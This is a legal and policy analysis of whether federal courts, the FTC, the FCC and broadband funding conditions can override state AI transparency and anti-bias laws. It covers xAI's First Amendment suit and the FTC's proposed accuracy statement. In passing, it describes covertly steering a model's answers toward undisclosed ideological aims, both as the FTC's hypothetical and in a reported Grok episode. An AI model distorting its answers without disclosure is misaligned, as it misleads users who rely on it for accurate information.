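Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, could win a ruling that undermines every AI transparency law. That could happen if the judges decide that facts about training data are not commercial speech. They could also rule much more narrowly, because the appeal concerns only whether Bernal should have granted a preliminary injunction.

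A broad First Amendment ruling against state transparency laws would complicate efforts to replace them with federal rules, because the amendment also binds Congress and federal agencies. Companies could raise the same objections to a bipartisan House bill, described by Sokhansanj and Arnold, that would have the FTC set its own disclosure rules for training data. They could also raise them against the federal reporting standard that the December order calls for the FCC to consider.

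### From facts to opinions

The Ninth Circuit gave its clearest guidance on 9 November 2026, in a case about climate disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court divided California's requirements and let the state make large companies report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court treated these figures as commercial speech, and the reporting requirement passed intermediate scrutiny because it gave investors accurate data.

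Two other duties probably violated the First Amendment. One covered emissions by a company's suppliers and customers. The court did not regard information about other people's conduct as commercial speech, and it noted that companies would often have to rely on estimates. The other duty was to publish a report on the financial risks of climate change, which would require a company to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and to judge how climate change should affect its business. The court thought this forced companies to express opinions on a politically contested subject.

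The ruling is preliminary and does not concern AI, but later Ninth Circuit panels, including the one that hears xAI's appeal, normally have to follow such a decision. The ruling also helps classify four kinds of documents that state AI laws require.

An **incident report** is probably the easiest to defend, because it covers what happened, when, and what the company did about it. Many states would have companies send these reports to an agency instead of publishing them. That may help, because Bernal took strict scrutiny as his starting point for duties to address the public. But filing with an official does not guarantee that a requirement will survive. The platforms in *X Corp.* also had to send their reports to the attorney general, who would have published them. If a company must also report how likely the accident is to happen again, or whether it shows that the technology is dangerous,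 it has to give judgements as well as facts.

A **summary of training data** is nearly as safe, because it mostly describes what a company did to build its own product. The questions about copyright and ownership are the easiest part to challenge. xAI could compare them to the questions about suppliers' emissions, because a developer that has copied billions of web pages does not know who owns them all. California can reply that AB 2013 asks only whether the datasets include any protected material. Any developer that trains on the open web can answer yes without investigating each page.

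A **published safety framework**, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, is the hardest of the four to classify. Where the developer describes its own procedures, the state can rely on the passage in *X Corp.* about existing policies. But the developer must also make predictions about disasters that have never happened, much as companies did in the climate-risk reports. The White House's leaked draft order dismissed catastrophic AI risk as speculative, which a challenger could cite as evidence that the subject is politically contested.

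States could cite the voluntary frameworks that leading developers already publish as evidence that a legal duty adds little burden. Companies could cite the same frameworks to argue that compulsion is unnecessary, since the Ninth Circuit treated voluntary climate disclosure as a less restrictive alternative. A state would then need to show that some developers publish nothing, or that companies abandon voluntary promises when they become inconvenient. A duty to publish and follow a safety procedure seems more likely than not to survive, but a duty to publish estimates of the chance of catastrophe would be at serious risk of being struck down after the November ruling.

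A **bias assessment** is the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge if it requires the company to say whether its system is unfair and how it will fix the problem. Sokhansanj and Arnold say assessments of possible bias are harder to defend than lists of data sources. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risk that their products would expose children to harmful content, because it required businesses to "opine on" that risk. A state could reduce the legal risk by asking for measurements. "The tool recommended 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants" is a factual statement, even if people disagree about what it means.

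Legislators also need evidence of a law's benefits. In the climate case, the court rejected California's argument that it was preventing misleading advertising, because the record did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled anyone. A legislature that wants to protect consumers by requiring training-data summaries should therefore find out whether consumers, or the journalists and researchers who advise them, use the summaries.

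### Are a model's answers the developer's speech?

AB 2013 compels statements by the company itself, so a court can decide a challenge to it without asking whether Grok's answers are protected speech. A court could not easily avoid that question if a state required xAI to change what Grok says.

Courts have not established a general rule. In a 2025 case about a Florida teenager's suicide, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's messages. Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the messages were speech.

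xAI takes the side of protection. Its Colorado suit relies on users' speech rights as well as its own, as Cooper and colleagues note. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson made a similar case in 2023. Developers make deliberate choices about how a model should answer, and people have a right to receive information even when no human wrote it. The Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives some support to the first point, because the majority treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression.

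Peter Salib, another law professor, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech because a developer does not know what its model will say to a particular user, so the answer does not communicate the developer's message. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content to an AI tool. Developers may also hesitate to call the answers their own, because that would make it harder to deny responsibility when an answer defames someone. Users' right to receive information is harder to dismiss, since it does not depend on what the developer meant.

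The Justice Department has avoided the issue in Colorado by relying on equal protection.

First Amendment protection for AI outputs would not necessarily defeat a law against bias. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without being a regulation of speech. A score that ranks job applicants is similar, because its main purpose is to decide whom to hire. An essay that a chatbot writes about affirmative action is much closer to ordinary expression. xAI could cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), which held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites that contradicted her beliefs. A state would therefore have a much better chance of defending limits on automated hiring decisions than rules about what a chatbot may say on politics.

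## Can the FTC or the FCC override state AI laws?

A federal agency can preempt state law only within the power Congress has given it, and normally only by issuing a regulation with the force of law. The FTC and the FCC have issued no such regulation on AI models, and probably could not issue one that overrode state AI laws. The FTC proposed a policy statement on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late, and had apparently not adopted it by the end of November. There is no sign that the FCC has opened the proceeding the December order asked for.

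### What an agency needs before it can preempt

The FCC lost the leading case on agency preemption, which concerned how quickly telephone companies write off their equipment. Companies recover the cost of equipment from customers over its expected life, so a company that writes off a $1,000 switch over five years instead of ten can charge $200 a year for it instead of $100. The FCC wanted faster write-offs and ordered the states to use its method when they set rates for local calls. It argued that the states' slower methods would frustrate national policy.

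The Supreme Court sided with the states in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) because Congress had left rates for in-state calls to state regulators. The Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act, let alone pre-empt" state legislation, until Congress gives it that power.

A federal agency can override state law when it has the authority to do so and uses it in a binding rule. In *Fidelity Federal v. de la Cuesta* (1982), a federal board had allowed the savings banks it supervised to demand full repayment of a mortgage when the borrower sold the house. California restricted the practice. The Supreme Court held that the board's regulation overrode California's rule because Congress had given the board broad control over how those banks operated.

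An agency's opinion about preemption carries much less weight. In 2006 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote in the introduction to a regulation that its approval of a medicine's label preempted most state lawsuits over the label. Diana Levine, who lost her forearm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, had won such a lawsuit in Vermont. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court let her keep the award. The Court did not defer to the FDA's view, partly because the agency had reversed its earlier position without letting the states comment.

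### The FTC's argument

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's long-standing test, a company deceives people if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decision. The test covers omissions as well as false statements.

The commissioners approved the proposal by two votes to none and took comments until 31 July, as the FTC (2026) announced. The text, FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), fills five pages of the Federal Register. Its argument runs as follows:

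1. AI companies have told the public, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim for the "best output possible" within technical and financial limits. The FTC's examples include xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
2. Users therefore reasonably expect accurate answers, and have no reason to expect answers distorted by "undisclosed ideological objectives".
3. A company that steers its system towards some other goal without saying so is likely to mislead those users. The FTC imagines a developer that secretly trains a model to change its answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices". Ordinary mistakes, or hallucinations, do not count, because nobody designed the system to make them.
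4. The company's motive is irrelevant, so a wish to comply with state law is no excuse.
5. The FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, but a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with section 5.

The last step is correct, since a state law that required deception would have to yield to section 5. But a company can't tell whether a particular law must yield until somebody identifies the deception it requires, and the FTC's only real candidate is Colorado's law.

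Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) explains the FTC's objection to Colorado's AI law. The original law required companies to guard against disparate impact, and the FTC thinks its replacement raises similar concerns because a developer might still be liable for discrimination by its customers. A developer that feared this liability could quietly alter its model's outputs. The law does not order companies to conceal anything, so the FTC is objecting to how they might respond to it.

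### A hiring tool under both laws

Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that predicts which applicants will do a job well. The tool recommends far fewer black applicants than white ones, and a state law, like Colorado's original statute, requires the company to take reasonable care to prevent such disparities.

The company may be able to drop a factor, such as gaps in employment history, that lowers black applicants' scores but doesn't predict job performance. The FTC would then have no loss of accuracy to object to. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of overlooking this possibility by treating every attempt to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy.

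Reducing bias in a hiring tool sometimes makes it less accurate. The distance between an applicant's home and the workplace may help predict who will stay in the job, but it may also lower the scores of people from mostly black neighbourhoods. Suppose the company stops using distance, and the share of correct predictions falls from 80% to 78%. An employer that paid for the most accurate tool available might reasonably feel misled if nobody told it about the drop.

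The company could, however, tell the employer in a notice above each list of candidates that the tool ignores distance from work to reduce racial disparities, and that this makes it slightly less accurate. The employer would then know what it was buying, and the company would still have done what the state asked. The FTC accepts that disclosure can prevent deception if it is prominent and persistent and the company does not bury it in the terms of service. Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* describes such a notice as a way to comply with both section 5 and Colorado's law.

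The simplest form of conflict preemption applies only when a company cannot obey both the state law and the federal law. To create that conflict, a state law would have to require a company to change its AI's output and also forbid it to disclose the change. The International Center for Law & Economics, a critic of many state AI laws, told the FTC it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to obey both.

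Since 1991, federal employment law has forbidden employers to alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race or sex. A state law that required a company to add points to black applicants' scores would probably conflict with that ban whether or not the company disclosed the change, so the FTC Act would add little to the case against the state law.

Disclosure also has practical difficulties. Arnold & Porter ask whether it would be enough to state that a system's outputs comply with discrimination law, and the FTC has not answered. A developer may sell its model to a second company that adapts it for a third, and the proposal does not make clear who must tell whom. The FTC is also concerned about the people a company uses a system on, so job applicants might need a notice as well as employers. These difficulties are reasons for the FTC to write clearer guidance, but they do not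 show that the two laws are incompatible.

### The best legal defence

A federal statute can also preempt a state law that obstructs the statute's purpose, even when a company could obey both. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could make this argument against laws like Colorado's. Under that argument, these laws pressure developers to alter outputs in ways that may be hard to explain fully or apply consistently, which makes undisclosed distortion more likely even though the laws don't require it.

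This is a better argument than the one the FTC published, but it has two weaknesses. The ban on deception exists so that buyers know what they are getting, and a state law that leaves companies free to inform buyers does not obstruct that purpose. Congress has also created the same pressure the FTC complains of, because disparate-impact liability under federal employment law gives employers the same reason to adjust a hiring tool. A court would struggle to find that Congress saw such adjustments as an obstacle to the FTC Act.

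The argument is weaker still against Colorado's replacement law, which dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) points out that the documentation and notices the law requires give people more accurate information. The law's liability provision divides fault between companies when somebody sues under existing discrimination law, and a developer is responsible only for uses it intended, marketed or otherwise provided for.

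### Objections from the states and advocacy groups

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) filed comments for 21 attorneys general, including those of California, Colorado and New York. They dispute that a model's output is neutral and truthful until state law corrupts it. Developers choose the training data and then train the model further to behave as they want. For example, they stop their models from helping people build weapons of mass destruction, even where the training data would allow it, and nobody regards this as suppressing accuracy.

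The attorneys general also cite the federal government's own cases. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, announced a $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup, whose software had automatically rejected older applicants. In February 2026 the Justice Department settled with a company over AI-generated job advertisements that excluded American workers. Federal officials expect companies to prevent some discriminatory outputs, and the FTC has not explained why preventing them becomes deceptive when a state requires it.

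The privacy group EPIC adds in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, including state law. It also argues that a biased system may itself be an unfair practice under section 5. When the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in its shops, it found that the system had especially injured black, Asian, Latino and women customers. On this reading, section 5 and the state laws often require the same thing.

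EPIC goes too far when it writes that complying with a state AI law "cannot" violate section 5. A company could adjust its hiring tool as the state required and then advertise it as unadjusted, which would be deceptive. Public Knowledge and its partners concede that state law would not be a defence then.

Neither side has much evidence about what consumers expect. EPIC cites a poll in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that AI systems used for jobs, loans and housing do not discriminate. The poll measures what people want from the law, which may differ from what they assume about a product. The FTC cited no survey, according to Public Knowledge and its partners, although it requires companies to have evidence for claims about their products.

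Public Knowledge and its partners also raise a First Amendment objection. They ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers that, because they had promised the truth, they must either change their editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer about their ideology. The comparison fits chatbots better than hiring tools, whose scores are mainly used to decide who gets an interview. The FTC would probably reply that it regulates misleading commercial claims, not editorial choices. But requiring a company to announce that it puts ideology before accuracy would make it express a contested opinion about itself, and courts have been suspicious of laws that do this.

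The three groups also suspect the FTC of uneven enforcement. After one update, xAI's Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The groups see this as exactly the kind of steering the FTC describes, and note that the agency has taken no action against xAI.

### Objections from market-oriented groups

Groups that usually favour light regulation were also sceptical, so the criticism is harder to dismiss as partisan. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, wrote to the FTC in March that the text of section 5 preempts no state law, and urged the agency to seek public comment before issuing anything. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that the established forms of implied preemption fit the FTC Act poorly. Courts have never held that the Act occupies the whole field of consumer protection, and states have long enforced similar laws of their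 own. The centre found the FTC's discussion of preemption too vague to be useful.

In a comment for the Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) agreed with the FTC that some state laws threaten free speech, but worried about letting federal regulators decide what makes a model "accurate". A future administration with different politics could use the same power against other answers.

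The FTC's proposed policy statement is most useful as a warning against secretly designing AI to pursue goals its users would not expect. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, accepted that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know about such goals. He thought parts of the statement rested on well-established principles and other parts departed from them. The FTC could keep the warning and drop the passage on preemption without losing much, because it can pursue a deceptive company whether or not state law is preempted.

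### Could a final statement or a rule do more?

On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) still called the FTC's policy statement on AI accuracy a "proposed agency statement". Adopting it would change little in law, because even a final statement would create no new duties by itself (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement*, 2026).

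The theory could reach a court in several ways. The FTC might bring a deception case against a company that blamed state law for its conduct, but the judge could decide that case without ruling on the state law. A state might instead sue a company for breaking its AI law, and the company might argue that section 5 preempted it. That defence would be awkward because the company would have to explain why it could not have told its customers the truth. The Justice Department could also use the theory in a suit against a state. In each case the judge would interpret section 5 independently, as *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires, and give the FTC's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved. Unlike the FDA before *Wyeth*, the FTC invited comments, but this helps its position only if it answers them.

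A binding FTC rule would be a more serious threat to state laws. Congress allows the FTC to write rules that define deceptive practices "with specificity", but the procedure is slow and the agency must show that the practice is prevalent. A rule requiring AI companies to disclose certain adjustments might be valid, and it would then override any state law that forbade the disclosure. Most state AI laws would be unaffected because they don't forbid that disclosure.

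In 1989 the FTC tried to override state laws by rule, declaring that certain state restrictions on optometrists, such as bans on practising in shopping centres, were unfair practices. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), holding that Congress had given the FTC power over businesses but had not clearly authorised it to treat a state's own legislation as an unfair practice. Public Knowledge and its partners argue that a rule on AI would fail for a similar reason. They rely on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it claims power over a matter of vast economic and political importance.

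### Why the FCC's power may not reach AI models

The FTC can pursue deception in most industries, but the FCC regulates only communication by wire and radio, and most state AI laws concern other subjects.

AI sometimes falls within that remit. In 2024 the FCC ruled that federal limits on calls with artificial voices apply to AI-generated voices. In October 2026 it was considering a conservative group's request to loosen its rules on political robocalls, including those with AI voices (Scripps News, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026). Both cases involve AI used in telephone calls, whereas California's SB 53 applies whether or not anyone uses the model over a telephone line.

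A court ruling about televisions may indicate the limits of the FCC's authority over AI. The FCC had ordered manufacturers to build copy protection into digital televisions so that viewers could not freely redistribute programmes. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), a federal appeals court held that the agency had no general authority over what a television does after it has received a broadcast. A chatbot likewise does its main work between two transmissions, producing an answer after the user's question reaches a data centre and before the network carries the answer back. The FCC has some authority over the network, but that authority does not obviously extend to the model.

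The FCC's most promising argument is that services like ChatGPT fit the Communications Act's definition of an "information service," which is the offering of a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" or otherwise handling information via telecommunications. But the definition also covers most websites, and Congress used the category largely to separate such services from the telephone companies that the FCC regulates closely. To regulate an information service, the FCC generally has to connect its action to a specific duty that Congress has given it.

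In 2005 the FCC adopted a policy statement on keeping the internet open. Three years later it ruled that the cable company Comcast had breached federal policy by interfering with customers' file-sharing, and ordered it to make disclosures. A federal appeals court threw out the order in *Comcast v. FCC* (2010) because no statute supported it. The court wrote that "[p]olicy statements are just that—statements of policy", which applies equally to the FTC's proposal.

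The same court later applied this reasoning to preemption. In 2018 the FCC repealed most of its net neutrality rules, which required equal treatment of internet traffic, and tried to stop the states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) the court upheld most of the repeal but rejected the blanket ban on state rules, because an agency cannot preempt state law in an area it has no power to regulate. California's net neutrality law later survived a challenge in the Ninth Circuit. The FCC could not block state rules for companies that carry internet traffic, so it will have a harder time blocking them for AI companies, which only send answers over those companies' networks.

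### The September 2025 inquiry

The FCC began looking at state AI laws before Trump signed the order. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry called "Build America: Eliminating Barriers to Wireline Deployments", mainly about the permits and fees that slow the laying of cables. It also asked whether state or local AI rules were hindering communications services.

The inquiry has a stronger legal basis than a disclosure standard for AI models would. Section 253 of the Communications Act bars state and local rules that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" a company from providing telecommunications service, and directs the FCC to preempt them after public comment. A state that banned phone companies from using AI to route calls might violate this section. But section 253 protects only telecommunications service, so the FCC could not use it to exempt a chatbot developer from SB 53 or a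 bank from Colorado's law on lending decisions. Section 253 also preserves even-handed state rules that are necessary to protect consumers or public safety.

Twenty-three attorneys general replied to an FCC inquiry on 17 December 2025, six days after Trump signed the order, arguing that Congress had given the agency no authority to preempt state AI laws. EPIC and two other groups filed their own objections the next day. An inquiry only gathers information, so the FCC would have to propose a specific action and take more comments before it could preempt anything.

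The disclosure standard in section 6 of the order would need a separate proceeding, whose deadline depends on the Commerce evaluation. Broadband Breakfast, which covers the FCC closely, listed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws in its November article but did not mention such a proceeding. The article is short and could have left it out, but a federal standard for AI models would have been major news for its readers.

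## Can the federal government withhold money from states over their AI laws?

Congress can make federal money depend on a state's AI laws, within limits. A federal agency can impose such a condition only if Congress has authorised it. Congress probably did not do so when it created BEAD, the broadband programme that the December order targets, but no court has ruled on this. By early December 2026 the Commerce Department had apparently published neither its list of "onerous" state AI laws nor the notice that would deny broadband money to states with laws on that list.

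Bullock still considers the funding provision the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation, because even an illegal threat to withhold money may deter a legislature. He quotes two commentators who warned in 2025 that small conservative states with large rural populations need the broadband money, while California and New York can afford to refuse it.

### How BEAD divides its money

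A formula in the BEAD statute divides the programme's $42.45 billion among the states, mainly according to how many of their homes and businesses lack good internet service. McGrail (2026), a former Commerce Department adviser who now works for an AI safety advocacy group, describes the rest of the process in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*.

Each state sends a proposal for spending its share to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Commerce Department. NTIA has to determine whether the proposed use is in "the public interest", serves the purposes of the statute and falls into one of six categories:

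- bringing service to places that lack it;
- connecting community institutions;
- collecting data, mapping and planning;
- installing broadband in apartment buildings;
- helping people to adopt broadband, including by providing devices;
- "any use determined necessary" by the head of NTIA to further the programme's goals.

If a state does not get approval, or does not use its full share in time, NTIA must redistribute the unused money to other states under the same formula.

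The $21 billion in non-deployment funds is left over largely because NTIA made states choose their construction projects again in 2025 and take the lowest bids. The original rules let states spend leftover money on uses such as telehealth, digital literacy and cybersecurity, according to StateScoop's *NTIA delays releasing guidance on how states can use ‘nondeployment’ BEAD funds* (2026). NTIA promised new guidance when it withdrew its approval for these uses.

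Officials describe the $21 billion as savings. Four House Democrats disagreed in a June letter from Rep. McClain Delaney's office (2026), calling the funds "state allocations—not discretionary federal reserves". The distinction matters legally because an AI condition on money that is part of each state's share would take away something Congress had already assigned, while a condition on federal savings looks more like the terms of a new offer.

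### Does the BEAD statute allow a condition about AI?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to spend, so NTIA needs a statute that lets it impose the condition. The order cites two subsections of the BEAD statute, 47 U.S.C. 1702(e) and (f), which cover the approval of proposals and the six permitted uses of the funds. The argument seems to be that AI applications create demand for fast networks, so a state law that burdens AI makes the networks less valuable. NTIA could then decide that funding such a state is not in the public interest.

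Both provisions concern how a state will use the money, although "public interest" is a broad phrase and the sixth category leaves a lot to the judgement of NTIA's head. If a state asks for $10 million to teach older people to use the internet, NTIA can ask whether the classes are worth that much, but the state's chatbot law is not part of the proposal.

McGrail raises two more objections. First, Congress fixed each state's share by formula and required NTIA to redistribute unused money by the same formula. Those rules would mean little if NTIA could cut off a state for unrelated reasons. Second, the demand argument has no obvious limit. Cryptocurrency applications use fast networks too, so by the same reasoning NTIA could withhold money from states that regulate cryptocurrency.

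A much narrower condition might be lawful. If a state proposed to buy an AI telehealth service that its own law prohibited, NTIA could reasonably refuse to pay for it because nobody in the state could use it. The order asks Commerce to go only as far as federal law allows, so this kind of condition might be all Commerce can impose. Such a condition would not affect a transparency law like California's SB 53.

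Congress considered a much broader link between BEAD and AI in June 2025. Senator Maria Cantwell's memorandum, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, argued that a Senate bill would use $500 million in new money to make every state in the programme give up regulating AI for ten years. Bullock reads the final drafts as putting at risk only the states that accepted some of the new money. Under either reading, the bill's supporters sought to amend the BEAD statute, which suggests they doubted the existing text was enough. This is modest evidence, because legislators often write bills to remove doubt, and courts give little weight to bills that fail.

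A court that found the statute ambiguous could still rule for the states under the major questions doctrine. McGrail thinks $21 billion and a national dispute over AI are important enough for NTIA to need clear permission from Congress. Courts have mostly used the doctrine against regulations, though, so the administration could argue that it does not apply to grants.

The notice might also need to go to Congress before it took effect. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NTIA should have submitted its June 2025 restructuring notice to Congress first, according to Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025). An AI notice for the same programme would probably be the same kind of rule. But the office cannot enforce its opinions, and NTIA kept approving states' plans under the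 restructured programme.

### Clear, related and not coercive

The Supreme Court also limits the conditions that Congress itself may attach to federal money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway grants from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The Court said a condition must promote the general welfare and must not require a state to violate the Constitution, and both tests are easy to meet here. A condition must also be clear, related to the programme and not coercive.

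Conditions on federal grants to states must be clear in advance. This rule comes from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), a case about a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities. The Court refused to read a federal grant statute as requiring states to pay for treatment in the least restrictive setting, because Congress had not stated that condition "unambiguously". A grant works somewhat like a contract, and a state cannot knowingly accept terms it has no way of knowing about.

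The BEAD statute never mentions AI. NTIA could reply that it would announce the condition in its notice before any state took the leftover money. McGrail answers that a state must be able to find the condition in the statute, or in rules that the statute clearly authorises, so this test still depends on how the statute is read. The timing also helps the states, because NTIA announced their shares in June 2023 and the Supreme Court has warned against surprising states with new conditions after they have joined a programme.

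**The condition must be related to the programme.** The drinking age had an obvious connection to roads, because teenagers drove to neighbouring states to buy alcohol and then drove home. It is much harder to see how a duty to publish a safety framework would stop anyone from laying cable, and Bullock finds the order's argument hard to take seriously. McGrail thinks the question is closer, because a judge who accepted the argument about demand for networks in interpreting the statute would probably accept it here too.

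Conditions on federal funding cannot be coercive. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found that states had no real choice about expanding Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, because those that refused risked losing all their existing Medicaid money. For BEAD, the federal broadband programme, McGrail uses West Virginia as an example of a state with a lot at stake. Its leftover BEAD money is roughly $570 million, or about 2.8% of its $20.4 billion budget.

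| Condition | What the state could lose | Share of its budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking age (*Dole*) | 5% of certain highway grants | Under 0.5% | Upheld |
| AI laws (BEAD, West Virginia) | About $570 million, once | 2.8% of one year's budget | No ruling |
| Medicaid expansion (*NFIB*) | All Medicaid funding, every year | Over 10% | Struck down |

West Virginia would lose more than five times the share of its budget that South Dakota risked, but little more than a quarter of the share at stake in *NFIB*. It would also lose the money only once, and spread over four years the loss would be 0.7% of the budget a year. Bullock calls the BEAD plan "arguably" coercive, but on these figures McGrail is probably right that a court would disagree. The states' strongest argument is that Congress never authorised the condition.

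### How courts have treated similar conditions

Since 2025 the administration has attached conditions from other executive orders to federal grants, and it has lost several of the resulting lawsuits. The closest comparison began in January 2025, when Trump directed officials to keep federal money from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The Transportation Department then required grant recipients to cooperate with immigration officers, and twenty states sued, including California, Colorado and New York.

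On 4 November 2025, in *State of California v. United States Department of Transportation*, Chief Judge John McConnell of the federal court in Rhode Island ruled for the states. He found that Congress had provided the money for transport and had not authorised a condition about immigration. He also held that the department had acted arbitrarily because it had not explained how states should cooperate, and that the condition was "not at all reasonably related" to the grants, as quoted in Land Line's *Immigration enforcement can’t be tied to DOT funding, court says*.

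The Justice Department filed a notice of appeal in January 2026 but did not pursue it, according to ENR's *DOJ Abandons Appeal, Cementing Ruling on DOT Grant Conditions*. The ruling stands, but no appeals court has upheld it. McConnell ordered the Transportation Department to remove the condition from its agreements with the states that had sued, according to Thompson Grants' *DOT Opts Not To Appeal Permanent Injunction*. A state that did not join a similar lawsuit over AI might have to file its own.

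Local governments have also won in court. In April 2025, a federal judge in the Northern District of California temporarily blocked action against 16 cities and counties under the sanctuary orders (*City and County of San Francisco v. Trump*). He thought the local governments would probably prove that the administration had violated the separation of powers and the limits on federal spending conditions.

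On 25 August 2026, in *County of King v. Turner*, the Ninth Circuit upheld most of an injunction against conditions on housing and transport grants, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. King County, which sued along with more than 70 other local governments, says the conditions came from Trump's executive orders. This ruling is also preliminary.

The government may not be able to end a lawsuit over withheld money by withdrawing the document that prompted it. In March 2026 the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, let states keep challenging a freeze on federal spending even though the White House budget office had cancelled the memorandum announcing it (Bloomberg Government's *Halt on White House Spending Freeze Upheld by First Circuit*, 2026).

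### Why a BEAD notice would be harder to challenge

The transport ruling relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act's ban on arbitrary decisions. Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from that Act. It also sent challenges to decisions "made under this section" to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must uphold them unless they involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. A notice could badly misread the statute without involving any such misconduct.

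The Transportation Department had made a related argument, citing statutes that send certain disputes directly to appeals courts. McConnell was unconvinced because the department's policy covered all its grants and did not invoke any of those statutes. NTIA would have a stronger argument that its notice falls under the BEAD statute's special rules, because the December order cites that statute by section number.

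States could reply that NTIA does not act "under" the statute when it does something the statute forbids. They could also bring constitutional claims, which courts are reluctant to let Congress block. But McGrail notes that in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court described the availability of challenges outside the normal review procedure as narrow, and refused to allow one where Congress had provided another route. Even with the better reading of the BEAD statute, the states could lose if they failed to persuade a judge that a route limited to corruption is not a real alternative.

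Suing early would help the states. In 2025 the Supreme Court indicated that claims to enforce payment under a grant contract belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which is poorly equipped to block a government policy. McConnell kept the transport case partly because the states were challenging a condition on agreements they had not yet signed. A state that accepted an AI condition and later lost its grant would be in a weaker position. Even a successful suit could take years, and Bullock thinks that prospect alone might discourage some legislatures.

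### Other federal grants

Section 5(b) of the order could put far more money at stake because it tells agencies to consider placing AI conditions on their discretionary grants. Bullock reports that the federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it through discretionary grants.

Whether an agency may impose such a condition depends on the grant. Congress has given some agencies so much discretion that they may be able to reject an applicant for almost any reason, and a few programmes may have a real connection to AI. An agency that funds trials of self-driving buses, for example, could sensibly prefer states where such buses are legal. It would be much harder to justify making bridge repair money depend on a state's rules for hiring software. Most discretionary grants lack BEAD's special limits on court review, so the transport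 ruling is a better guide to those grants than to BEAD.

If many agencies imposed the same condition at once, the combined loss might be a large enough share of a state's budget to make a coercion claim under *NFIB* plausible.

States with conflicting AI laws would have to promise not to enforce them. But a state transport department that applies for a grant usually has no power to suspend a statute or stop the state's attorney general from enforcing it. The federal agency would need a signature from someone with that power, and in some states only the legislature may be able to give that assurance.

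### The missing list and notice

On 6 March 2026, five days before the evaluation of state AI laws and the BEAD notice were due, NTIA announced that it needed more time. It had yet to issue guidance on which states might be ineligible for the money and how states could spend it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, attributed the delay to the volume of comments on possible uses. StateScoop reported that more than 1,700 people had attended the agency's listening sessions.

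Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported on 24 April that Commerce had not completed or publicly announced either document. Some apparently machine-written websites say the evaluation has been published, but neither Commerce nor any established news organisation seems to have confirmed this.

Officials kept setting new dates for the spending guidance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that he expected a plan within two months. On 30 June Roth promised the guidance "this summer", but said only that there was "no final decision" on the AI notice and that it would comply with the law (Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). Neither the guidance nor the notice had been released by the end of September, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026).

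Commerce does not appear to have published the list or the notice since then. A federal list of unacceptable state laws would have been hard to miss, though Commerce could have published both documents with little publicity.

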